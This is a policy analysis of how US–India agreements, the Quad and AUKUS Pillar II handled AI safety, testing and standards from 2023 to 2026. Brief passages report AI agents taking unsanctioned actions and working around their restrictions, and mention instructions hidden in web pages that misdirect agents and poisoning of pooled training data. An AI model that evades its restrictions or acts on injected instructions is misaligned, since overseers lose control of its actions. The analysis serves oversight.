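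Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, the two national security advisers, held their last meeting on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Biden left office. The resulting White House fact sheet, *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025), finally includes a separate phrase on AI safety. The governments reported "promoting safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI" at the end of an item otherwise about using AI for national security. A second item describes a framework, still in development, for investing in each other's AI industries and "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology". Diffusion here means the spread of chips and models to other countries, so the protections are mainly export controls.

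Sullivan gave a speech at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi on the same day, published as Sullivan (2025), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the two countries had to shape the rules for critical technologies as well as build them together. His example was space, where India had joined the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civilian exploration. For AI, he said, the two countries would "need to continue to drive similar efforts". After two years of iCET, its American founder still regarded shared rules for AI as largely future work.

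In practice iCET had produced research grants, a defence product and some access to computing networks. None of the later fact sheets reports a common standard or benchmark. A year after the launch, Mohanty (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, still recommended that the two countries work together on setting standards and commit to principles such as fairness and transparency, even if they regulated differently. The two governments may have pursued standards elsewhere, such as in the Quad, where they also cooperated on technology with Australia and Japan. Fact sheets also tend to report successes, so a missing item may only mean there was nothing to announce.

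### TRUST and the infrastructure roadmap

Trump received Modi in Washington on 13 February 2025, the day before Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute. The two leaders replaced iCET with TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"). Their main promise on AI under TRUST was a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure", which the governments would prepare with private industry by the end of the year (joint statement, PMINDIA, 2025).

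The roadmap was to identify obstacles to financing, building, powering and connecting large-scale AI infrastructure "of US origin" in India, and to set milestones and future actions. In practice, this meant data centres filled with American chips. The governments would also encourage investment, cooperate on access to processors, and support new models and applications for "solving societal challenges".

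This is a better promise than any on AI in the iCET fact sheets because it specifies a product, partners and a deadline. A roadmap for data centres could also have covered safety, for instance by saying how operators should protect a model's weights, or what tests a model must pass before a hospital or ministry uses it. The governments did promise to address "the protections and controls necessary to protect these technologies", and to encourage the use of "verified technology vendors", but these phrases concern who supplies the technology and who might steal or divert it. The joint statement uses the word "safety" in connection with spaceflight, navigation and crime, but not AI.

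The new administration rewrote the whole relationship around trade, defence and energy, and dropped the old language on AI along with much else. The Wire's *What Key Issues Are Dropped From India-US Joint Statement* compared the text with the last joint statement under Biden and found that climate change, health and the war in Ukraine had also disappeared. The change is therefore not good evidence of a considered decision about AI safety.

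The public record does not show whether the governments finished the roadmap. *US - India TRUST Initiative (formerly iCET)*, from India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, calls the roadmap a "flagship element" and notes that milestones "were expected by end 2025", but it lists no milestones and does not link to a roadmap. The two governments' AI statement of February 2026, issued seven weeks after the deadline, does not mention the roadmap. The governments may have completed a version and kept it private, or absorbed the work into later agreements.

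The same office describes TRUST as jointly steered by the two national security advisers, as iCET was. Because the security advisers were in charge both when the governments wrote about trustworthy AI and when they stopped, their involvement alone cannot explain the change in language.

### The February 2026 statement

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth of the global summits that began at Bletchley Park. On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, and the Indian and US governments issued a Joint Statement on the US–India AI Opportunity Partnership. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* describes the statement as a bilateral addendum to the Pax Silica Declaration. Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) prints the full text. The statement is short, with three priorities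 and a few paragraphs of introduction and conclusion.

Before setting out the priorities, the governments say they want to "move beyond the paralysis of fear" and embrace "the dynamism of AI opportunity". They do not explain who is paralysed, or by fear of what. The phrase could mean fear of the harms that strict regulation targets, such as job losses or dangerous models, or a general reluctance to adopt AI.

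In the next sentence, the governments state their shared belief that "a significant risk facing the free world" is not AI's advancement "but the failure to lead it". In June 2023, Biden and Modi had used almost the same words, "significant risks", about AI itself. The phrase "a significant risk" leaves room for others, so a government could sign this sentence while also worrying about biological weapons, but the statement mentions no other risk from AI.

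The first priority is "pro-innovation regulation". The two governments "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that favour new technology and attract investors. This is the strongest promise in the statement, since elsewhere they only "plan", "seek", "aim", "endeavor" and "intend". But it is so vague that almost any policy could satisfy it. A law requiring companies to test powerful models before release would not obviously break the pledge, because its supporters could argue that tested products attract customers and investors. A company that opposed such a law could still quote the pledge to either government in support of its case.

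The governments say in this passage that they want to help "builders, coders, creators, startups" and platforms to "test, deploy, and scale rapidly to build secure and trusted AI ecosystems". Testing here is a step companies take before bringing a product to market, and the governments present security and trust as results of letting companies move quickly. Neither government commits to testing anything or reviewing the companies' results.

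"Trusted" has a different meaning from "trustworthy", the word in the 2023 texts. Trustworthiness is a property of an AI system that a benchmark can at least try to measure. In the 2026 statement, the governments apply "trusted" to collaboration between countries and to semiconductor supply as well as to AI. In supply-chain policy, the word usually describes the supplier. A chip is trusted if it comes from a friendly country and nobody has tampered with it. A data centre could meet that description and still run a model that gives dangerous advice or ignores its instructions.

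The second priority covers energy, minerals, skilled workers and semiconductors, and the third covers venture capital, research partnerships, data centres and access to processors. Part of the third repeats the TRUST statement almost word for word but omits its reference to protections and controls. The partnership statement sets no budget or deadline and does not mention a safety institute, although each country had announced one by then.

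### What AI companies promised at the same summit

On 19 February, the day before the joint statement, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary promises by companies. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists seven large foreign signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

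The companies committed to studying how people use their AI systems and publishing anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. They also committed to improving how they evaluate AI systems across languages, cultures and local uses. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process's international code of conduct for developers.

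The commitments include testing, but mainly of whether a model works well. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the aim is to make frontier models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. This can overlap with safety, since a model that misunderstands a question in Tamil about a medicine may harm the person who asked. The same tests could also check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but the commitment doesn't require companies to do this.

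Companies also remain free to choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitment "a massive step forward" but explain why this freedom is a weakness. They point out that some languages with millions of speakers have only one benchmark, and that many existing tests are translations of English ones. A translated health test may contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, companies to publish the results, and independent evaluators, including people from AI safety institutes, to check them.

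The companies had promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks and to set thresholds for unacceptable danger. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* records that they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. All seven of the foreign companies on The Asia Group's list had signed in Seoul. They did not withdraw those promises in New Delhi, and the new commitments are best understood as an addition on a different subject. But the summit's host government chose to ask them next for commitments on usage data and languages, and did not revisit the thresholds.

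The two governments did support some work on testing that week by endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text adopted by nearly ninety countries and international organisations. One of its products is a "Trusted AI Commons", which The Asia Group describes as a pool of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice for secure and reliable AI. This resembles the iCET clause of 2023. The two countries still supported shared benchmarks, but through a large voluntary group rather than their own agreement.

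### The case for opportunity, and the case against

The United States argues that countries gain more from using AI soon than from waiting for their own industry or for global rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi and presented what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". In his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that no country could realistically build every part of the technology alone, but that a country could adopt AI quickly and keep its strategic autonomy, with American companies supplying the parts it lacked. The United States also had a commercial reason to make this argument. According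 to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to speed up exports of the "American AI stack", from chips and servers to models and applications.

India had practical reasons to agree. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had put it in the second tier of a new export regime, which capped its imports of the processors used to train AI. ISAS's *India and the United States* treats the new partnership as a way out of that position and a remedy for India's shortage of computing power. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, has argued that the benefits of AI come from its use in farming, healthcare, education and other sectors. To a government with that view, the harm from a delay in getting processors is easy to see, because clinics and schools go without AI tools. Vaishnaw presented the company commitments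 as a Global South approach that "balances innovation with equity and real-world impact", according to DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

Critics said more about the summit as a whole than about the bilateral statement, but many of their points apply to both. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Those subjects are also missing from the US–India statement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more positive. He called it "a good sign" that the companies had made any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

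Others raised concerns about dependence. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a French competitor of the American AI suppliers, said that every organisation needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button" of the AI it relies on. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, thought countries that doubted their partner should prepare a "Plan B".

The governments' weakest argument is that leadership in AI is itself a protection. Being ahead helps a country influence standards and avoid depending on a rival, but it does not make a model behave as intended. A bigger lead over China would not have prevented the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that Britain's institute disclosed in July 2026. A belief in leadership can also discourage testing, because a government that fears falling behind will be reluctant to hold back a model while evaluators finish their work.

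But adoption can also support safety, because India cannot test advanced models without processors, which the partnership could supply. That same month, two think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and ORF America, suggested a way to combine the two aims. Alongside many commercial proposals, SCSP's *U.S. India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026) recommended that American and Indian agencies develop joint protocols for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. This proposal would have come close to an AI safety commitment and suited a partnership about security and growth, but the governments did not include it in their statement.

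### A softer text and a spoken assurance

*India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (Onmanorama, 2026) reports that India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, met Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, in April 2026, and that the two agreed to advance cooperation on AI. In June, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington, 35 governments signed a wider statement with almost the same title and structure as the US-India one (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*).

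The text signed by the 35 governments omits the "paralysis of fear" and the sentence about failing to lead. The United States and India had pledged "to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that promote innovation, whereas the 35 governments "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that do so. The text adds workers, citizens and communities to the builders and start-ups. Companies are still to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems", but no longer "rapidly". The broader group evidently needed milder wording, which suggests that the sharpest phrases from February were not essential to the partnership. The signatories added no promises about safety, evaluations or incidents.

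On the sidelines of the same summit, Indian officials raised a different worry with the Americans. They feared that a sudden export restriction could cut India off from advanced AI after its public services had come to depend on it. Krishnan said afterwards that there was "an understanding" that the United States would not withdraw technology it had already provided, and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). Helberg posted that the future of AI would depend on "who builds first and builds the most capacity" rather than on who regulates first.

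Yet the American government was already restricting some models because of their risks. Helberg told reporters at the summit that Washington saw danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", and that this led to a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing its most advanced models, so that friends and partners did not come under attack (The National (2026)). This was a narrow safety policy that the United States ran alone. If American officials hold back a model because of what it can do to a power grid, the officials responsible for India's grid would benefit from seeing the evaluation and would find the delay easier to accept. An agreement to share such findings would serve India's interest in security and predictable access, but there is no sign that either side proposed one.

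### The five tests

| Text | Names a risk? | Promises an action? | Assigns a body? | Money or a date? | Record of delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCET, January 2023 | No | Coordination on standards and benchmarks | No | No | None in later fact sheets |
| Leaders' statement, June 2023 | Yes, discrimination and bias | Only "collaboration" | No | None for safety | Research grants, but no reported work on bias |
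| iCET and leaders' texts, June and September 2024 | No | Nothing on AI safety | No | None for safety | Nothing to deliver |
| iCET, January 2025 | No | "Promoting" safe development | No | No | None reported |
| TRUST, February 2025 | No | A roadmap, but for infrastructure | The governments, with industry | End of 2025 | No roadmap on India's TRUST page |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, February 2026 | Only the failure to lead | A pledge on regulation, none on testing | No | No | Nothing on safety to deliver |
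| New Delhi commitments by companies, February 2026 | Only weak performance in some languages | Yes, better evaluations | The companies | 2027, for usage data only | Not yet due |

Trump's return explains the change in tone, but the two governments had dropped the item on standards and benchmarks from the iCET fact sheet by June 2024, when Biden was still president and Sullivan and Doval were still in charge. They did so before anyone in Washington objected to it. They had not assigned the work to an agency or set a deadline, so nobody had to explain the omission.

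## The Quad's technology principles and standards work

The United States and India could have taken their work on AI benchmarks into the Quad, their group with Australia and Japan. The four leaders held their first summit in March 2021 and created a Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group. Digital Watch's *Australia, India, Japan, and USA create critical and emerging technology working group* lists the working group's five tasks: to draft a statement of principles, help coordinate technical standards, encourage cooperation on telecoms, follow trends in fields such as biotechnology, and hold talks on supply chains. AI isn't on the list, but technical standards are one of the few ways to turn a phrase like "trustworthy AI" into requirements for companies.

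The Quad only loosely fits the definition of a security-led pact, since leaders and foreign ministers speak for it. At a workshop in Tokyo in August 2024, officials and experts from the four countries complained that it was "overcorrecting away from the appearance of a security grouping" (NESA Center, *2nd San Diego Process* (2024)). But its ministers justify much of their technology cooperation as economic security.

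### What the two sets of principles say

The working group's first task led to the Quad's *Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (2021), which the leaders issued that September. The four governments affirm that democratic values and human rights should shape technology. They oppose its use for authoritarian surveillance, terrorism and disinformation, and say it should not lead to unfair discrimination. Developers "should also build in safety and security-by-design approaches", which means planning for safety from the start.

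The text does not mention AI. The governments are "committed" to measures including shared research agendas, exchanges of researchers and fewer barriers to sharing data. On safety, they only say what companies should do and do not offer to check whether companies do it.

The leaders added the Quad's *Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards* at their summit in May 2023, and this text is closer to AI safety. The governments affirm that standards should give priority to "trustworthy characteristics", including security-by-design, privacy, safety and the management of unwanted bias. They also want standards that prevent misuse and do not encourage activities that harm users. But they don't explain what would make a product safe, and their only worked example is about cybersecurity. AI appears once, in a sentence supporting diverse and inclusive data sets. Such data sets matter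 for fairness but have little to do with dangerous abilities or loss of control.

The governments call these principles "voluntary" and commend them to standards bodies. They also insist that industry should lead the writing of standards. Safety standards don't usually come about this way, even though companies know the technology best. *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes standards that companies follow out of self-interest, such as those for Wi-Fi, from standards that need outside pressure, such as those for seatbelts. A company loses customers if its equipment can't connect to anyone else's, but it may lose nothing by skipping a safety test. Hogeveen and colleagues find that governments and regulators are the main force behind standards for public security and consumer safety.

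### How a principle could become a requirement

If the four governments wanted to give "safety" a specific meaning for AI, they would first need to agree on a specific demand. For example, they might want every chatbot developer to test whether users can get around the safeguards in each language the product is offered in, and to record the results.

The four Quad governments would then have to persuade a standards organisation. Hogeveen and colleagues describe a technical standard as a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. For AI, the main forum is SC 42, a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. According to ISO, the committee dates from 2017 and has an American secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, so the Quad has no seat, and each government would have to work through its own national body and win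 over other countries. The committee approves new projects at its plenary meetings, one of which took place in Delhi (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026)), and experts then draft the text.

Even after publication, the standard would bind companies only if a government wrote it into law or refused to buy products that didn't meet it. Trade rules give governments a reason to go through this slow process, because the World Trade Organization uses international standards as a benchmark when it judges whether a national rule is an unjustified barrier to trade. A country that required its own chatbot test would be easier to challenge than one that required the international test.

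There is a precedent in cybersecurity. A computer security centre in Britain's trade department had the job of writing criteria for evaluating security products and a code of good practice. This work led to a British standard in 1995, which became the basis for the ISO 27000 series in 2005, now the global benchmark for managing information security. The process took at least ten years and started from a government office's draft. The Quad's principles are much less detailed than a code of practice, so its members would still have to write such a draft.

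### How far AI has travelled

At their September 2021 summit, the Quad's leaders promised contact groups on technical standards for AI and advanced communications. They set up an International Standards Cooperation Network in 2023, and in 2024 they announced "Track 1.5" dialogues on AI and advanced communications, which include both officials and outside experts (The Diplomat, *The Quad's Role Amid China-US Tech Competition*). These arrangements could help the four governments agree on a shared position.

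There is no public sign that the Quad countries agreed on a joint AI proposal to any standards body. The main texts that Quad ministers and leaders issued in 2025 and 2026 do not report one. This is weak evidence, because the four countries would submit such a proposal through their national bodies and might not mention the Quad. But they have announced standards work in other fields, such as communications and digital identity.

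Lack of expertise may be part of the reason. Hogeveen and colleagues consulted officials, standards experts, companies and civil-society groups in Australia and India in 2022 and 2023, while the two governments were discussing standards more intensively through the Quad. They found that policymakers and technologists only partly understood how standards bodies work, especially on AI.

Meanwhile, MLCommons, an organisation that produces benchmarks, reports that two standards in SC 42's series on AI testing have reached the publication stage and refer to its benchmarks. One of the standards covers techniques for testing AI systems. The four governments could now adopt such a standard or propose additions on dangerous abilities.

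### From the 2024 summit to Manila

The Quad leaders met in Delaware on 21 September 2024 and issued *The Wilmington Declaration* (2024). Besides the dialogues, their AI agenda included AI-ENGAGE, a programme of joint research on AI, robotics and sensors to help farmers in the Indo-Pacific. Better forecasts or pest detection could help farmers, but the project applies AI to agriculture and does not test how AI systems behave.

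India was due to host the next summit in 2025, but the leaders did not meet again until 17 November 2026, in Manila. Foreign ministers continued to meet in the meantime. The Quad's *Joint Statement from the Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Washington* (2025), issued in July, made critical and emerging technology one of four priorities but did not mention AI. The accompanying fact sheet, the Quad's *2025 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2025), refers to "expanding our work on artificial intelligence", and AI-ENGAGE is the only AI project it describes.

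The ministers met three times in 2026, in New Delhi, Manila and Atlanta, as The New Indian Express reported in *'Delivering results for people in Indo-Pacific'* (2026). In their May statement, the Quad's *Foreign Ministers' Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), they called AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity" and welcomed Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. They promised standards work "in the coming months" on next-generation communications, digital identity, and training people to take part in standards bodies, but none of it was specifically about AI. They valued technical standards for improving network security, encouraging innovation and reducing dependence on single suppliers, and did not repeat the 2023 list of trustworthy characteristics. Their closest reference to a danger from AI was a commitment to help partners counter terrorists who use "emerging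 technologies".

AI received much more attention and money in October, when the ministers said in Atlanta that they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance to widen access to trusted technology, partly through a new "Quad SI Accelerator". Jha (2026), in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)*, notes that the ministers did not say how much each country would pay or how they would distribute the money. The ministers also planned to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware before these caused disruption.

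"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and many of them worry about losing control of it. The Quad's texts instead use the term in describing a programme to spread ordinary AI.

The leaders endorsed the plan in Manila. According to the Quad's *Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), the Accelerator is meant to coordinate and fund support for access, deployment and technical assistance. Technical assistance could include help with testing, but the leaders did not mention testing, safeguards or AI incidents. They announced closer cooperation on cybersecurity in response to a rapid increase in cyber incidents. Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026) describes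 an agenda centred on maritime security, surveillance and cyber cooperation.

None of these statements mentions the Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group or any AI publication by it, though the group may still be active. Participants in the Tokyo workshop who knew the Quad's working groups said the groups existed mainly to help governments coordinate, and other participants complained that few people knew about them.

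### Does the Quad set norms?

Statements of principle can matter even when nobody can enforce them. Hogeveen and colleagues argue that international norms shape agendas and give governments something to cite before domestic law exists. They name the Quad, UNESCO and NATO among the bodies that have used declarations in this way on AI, and note that in most cases the international commitments came before national plans. On this view, the 2023 principles gave officials from four large democracies a common vocabulary they could use in any standards meeting.

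The same researchers list the weaknesses of norms: they are voluntary, have no enforcement mechanism and are usually abstract enough for each party to interpret in its own way. The order of events is poor evidence of influence, since a government can sign a declaration and later write a plan for unrelated reasons. Better evidence that the Quad had set a norm on AI safety would be a national rule, a procurement condition or a draft standard that drew on its principles.

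The criticism from Tokyo was harsher. The 46 participants, from ministries, companies, universities and think tanks, concluded that "a lack of specificity is undermining the Quad agenda", above all in technology. They wanted AI work to focus on ethical and development standards and on sectors such as farming. Their most useful proposal, reported by the NESA Center, was that the Quad should "decide and declare" its approach to AI regulation, whether it follows the European Union's classification of risks, devises its own or leaves the matter to each country. Without such a decision, the four countries' standards experts have no common instructions on what "safety" requires.

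*The Quad's work does not stop between summits*, a Lowy Institute analysis, defends the Quad's informality, arguing that the four governments can cooperate where their interests overlap without settling their other differences, and that most of the real work happens among ministers and officials. The record on maritime security supports this. During the two years without a summit, the Quad sent observers on a joint coast guard mission and planned a patrol aircraft exercise for 2027. The claim that the Quad only issues statements is therefore too broad, because it can organise practical cooperation when its members want it.

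For AI safety, though, the claim is largely right. The Quad did no public work on AI testing during its two years without a summit, and the AI programme that followed is about access. The change in emphasis came after Trump returned to office, whereas the benchmarks had already disappeared from the US–India texts under Biden. American preferences are therefore a more likely explanation here than in the US–India case, although the other three governments also endorsed the new texts. Members can also pursue AI safety outside the Quad, and all four signed the Bletchley declaration of November 2023.

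### The five tests

| Text | Names a risk? | Promises an action? | Assigns a body? | Money or a date? | Record of delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology principles, September 2021 | Misuse and discrimination, but not from AI specifically | No action on safety | No | No | Nothing on safety to deliver |
| Standards principles, May 2023 | Unwanted bias and misuse, in general terms | Support for principles, but no particular standard | No | No | No joint AI standard reported |
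| Ministers' statement, May 2026 | None specific to AI | Standards work in other fields | No | "In the coming months", but not for AI | Continued work on digital identity standards |
| SI Accelerator, October and November 2026 | No | Access, deployment and technical assistance | The Accelerator | More than $85 million in all, with no stated share for the Accelerator | Too early |

None of the four texts contains an AI safety commitment. The assistance announced in Atlanta is substantial, but the ministers did not say how much would go through the Accelerator. Governments that receive AI systems with this help will need a way to test whether those systems work safely in their own languages and public services. The four members have not announced how they will distribute the money, so they could still spend part of it on such tests and take the methods to SC 42.

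## AUKUS Pillar II and the testing of military AI

Australia, Britain and the United States test AI systems together through AUKUS. They have swapped the AI models that their uncrewed systems use to find targets, jammed robotic vehicles to see whether they would keep working, and run submarine-hunting software on a patrol aircraft. No comparable testing appears in the public record of the UK–India, US–India or Quad pacts. However, most of the AUKUS trials measured whether a military system could do its job, which is only part of what an AI safety institute tries to find out.

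### How Pillar II works

Australia is acquiring nuclear-powered submarines under Pillar I of AUKUS. Pillar II covers six fields: quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, and autonomy and AI. The Australian Department of Defence describes Pillar II's mission as faster delivery of advanced capabilities, "with a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives".

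An AI and Autonomy Working Group, with members from all three countries, runs the AI trials. In 2024 its British lead was Commodore Rachel Singleton, who headed the Ministry of Defence's AI centre. The group's main project, Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), is a collection of AI tools and autonomy software that all three countries contribute to and test in combination. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced plans to build RAAIT into national programmes during 2024.

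On 30 May 2026 the ministers chose Pillar II's first "signature project", a set of payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. They expect deliveries to start in 2027, so technology that the partners have so far tested in exercises should soon reach military units.

### The trials from Upavon to California

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) organised the first AI trial, held on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, in the south of England. Australian, British and American systems worked as a single swarm to detect and track military targets in real time, in a setting meant to resemble an operation. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* reports that, for the first time in the partnership, the countries exchanged AI models and retrained models together while the systems were in flight.

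Retraining matters because a detection model learns from labelled examples. A model trained mostly on images of tanks in a desert may miss a tank under trees. Engineers can correct this by labelling new images, adjusting the model until it recognises them, and sending the new version to the aircraft. If they do this during a flight, the swarm can learn to find a target it missed an hour earlier.

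The next trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments), tested autonomous vehicles under hostile interference. It was held in Australia, where American and British vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route while the Australians attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with positioning signals such as GPS. According to the UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* (2024), the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. Guy Powell, Dstl's technical authority for the trial, said the partners needed to understand "how robust these systems are when subject to attack". The government reported "a large number of missions" but not how many the vehicles completed.

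Later in 2024 the partners described a trial at Project Convergence, a large multinational exercise hosted by the United States. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a joint team on the ground retrained the AI models and loaded them back onto the aircraft. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* (2024) describes drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy" ground targets. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the strikes were simulated and quotes Kimberly Sablon, a US defence official responsible for trusted AI, who said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data.

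That October the partners practised controlling each other's equipment at long range. Operators in the United States steered autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay steered systems off the American coast.

At Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners used RAAIT technology on aircraft, land vehicles and boats to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. A military headquarters directed the operation, which included simulated strikes. An Australian P-8A patrol aircraft also carried jointly developed algorithms for the first time, to analyse data from sonobuoys, floating listening devices dropped to find submarines. The Australian Department of Defence reports that the algorithms let crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone, but gives no figures for speed or false alarms.

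The trial on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, part of the British Army's Warfighting Experiment, focused on whether equipment from different countries could work together. The three forces flew uncrewed aircraft and passed mission and sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. In October the partners held a demonstration at sea off Southern California that combined autonomous and crewed systems. It was still under way on 23 October, when *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reported on it.

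The official announcements of the earlier trials describe what the partners attempted but include very little about how well it went. None gives a detection rate, a count of wrongly identified targets or the time that retraining took. The partners have formally compared other technology. In the summer of 2025 they benchmarked four Australian and four American quantum clocks side by side in a Washington laboratory. They have not announced a similar comparison of their AI models. There is a good military reason to keep scores secret, since knowing how often a drone misses a tank would help an enemy, but without them outsiders cannot judge whether the systems are getting more reliable.

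### What these trials measure, and what a frontier evaluation measures

Military test and evaluation checks whether a defence system works reliably and within set limits under operational conditions. It starts from a defined task. If a drone's task is to find armoured vehicles, testers can count how many it finds and how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. They can also check whether an allied headquarters can use the output, and measure how long engineers take to retrain the model for new terrain.

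A frontier model has no single task, so an institute that evaluates one has to search for abilities and behaviour that its developer may not have intended. A high score can reveal a danger, such as skill at planning cyber-attacks, whereas a drone that scores highly at finding tanks has passed its test. Evaluators also don't need to check whether a tank detector will deceive its operator or help an amateur make a pathogen, because it only labels images.

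Neither kind of test can therefore replace the other. A swarm's success in every AUKUS trial would not show whether a general-purpose model is safe to use in a headquarters, and a model that passes a biological-weapons evaluation could still confuse an ambulance with a troop carrier.

The two fields are getting closer, though, because armed forces have begun to use general-purpose AI. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that governments should treat the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones as a weapon system in its own right. If a frontier model performed that role, its users would need to know whether it identified targets correctly and whether it stayed within its instructions.

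The trials so far overlap most clearly with AI safety in testing robustness to attack. A false satellite signal can make a vehicle miscalculate its position, much as an instruction hidden in a web page can misdirect an AI agent that reads it. In both cases testers want to know whether the system acts on the corrupted input and whether anyone notices in time. But the attacks reported from TORVICE were on sensors, signals and positioning. The UK government did not report attempts to fool the AI models themselves, for instance with camouflage designed to defeat a detector, or to plant misleading examples in their training data. Corrupted training data becomes a greater danger when allies pool data, because one corrupted dataset could degrade all three countries' models.

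Human control also concerns both military testers and frontier AI evaluators. A military trial can measure whether an operator receives a warning soon enough to cancel a strike, and whether the command to stop gets through when an enemy jams the radio link. Frontier evaluators also have to check whether the AI would work around such a command. In cases that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026, some agents worked around their restrictions. A British announcement about the AUKUS trials includes an assurance of human control, but the partners have not published a test of it.

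Rapid retraining, the achievement the partners advertise most, also creates a safety problem. A test result applies to the version tested, and retraining a model to recognise one vehicle may make it worse at recognising another. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, warns of AI components that change faster than the methods for validating them in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026). The accounts of Upavon and Project Convergence do not mention any check on the retrained models before they went back into use.

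Thurnherr would share a frontier model's weights, and access to it before release, with particular trusted allies at most. At Upavon, three allies that already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement did exchange working AI models. This supports the idea that security officials can arrange exchanges too sensitive for a civilian network, but it does not show that they could do the same for frontier AI. The governments controlled the models they exchanged, whereas a frontier model usually belongs to a company, which would have to agree.

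### Where the rules on responsible use come from

In the announcement about Upavon, the US defence department wrote of "the shared values of safe and responsible AI", and similar phrases recur in later announcements. The partners have not published a common AUKUS rulebook that defines these terms. The British account of Project Convergence, published on 9 August 2024, includes an assurance that AUKUS develops and deploys AI in a way that "ensures context-appropriate meaningful human control", while the Australian account from the same day mentions only the values of safe and responsible use. The Australian defence department's overview of Pillar II activities refers to the partners' "respective" international obligations and commitments, which suggests that each country answers for its own conduct.

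#### The Political Declaration

The closest thing to a shared text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists Britain and Australia among the new signatories and notes that the declaration is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation.

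Its content is nonetheless closer to AI safety than anything the AUKUS partners have published jointly. States that endorse it agree that they should test military AI rigorously within its defined uses and throughout its life. They also agree that, for systems that keep learning, they should make sure critical safety features have not degraded, a concern that applies to retraining in flight.

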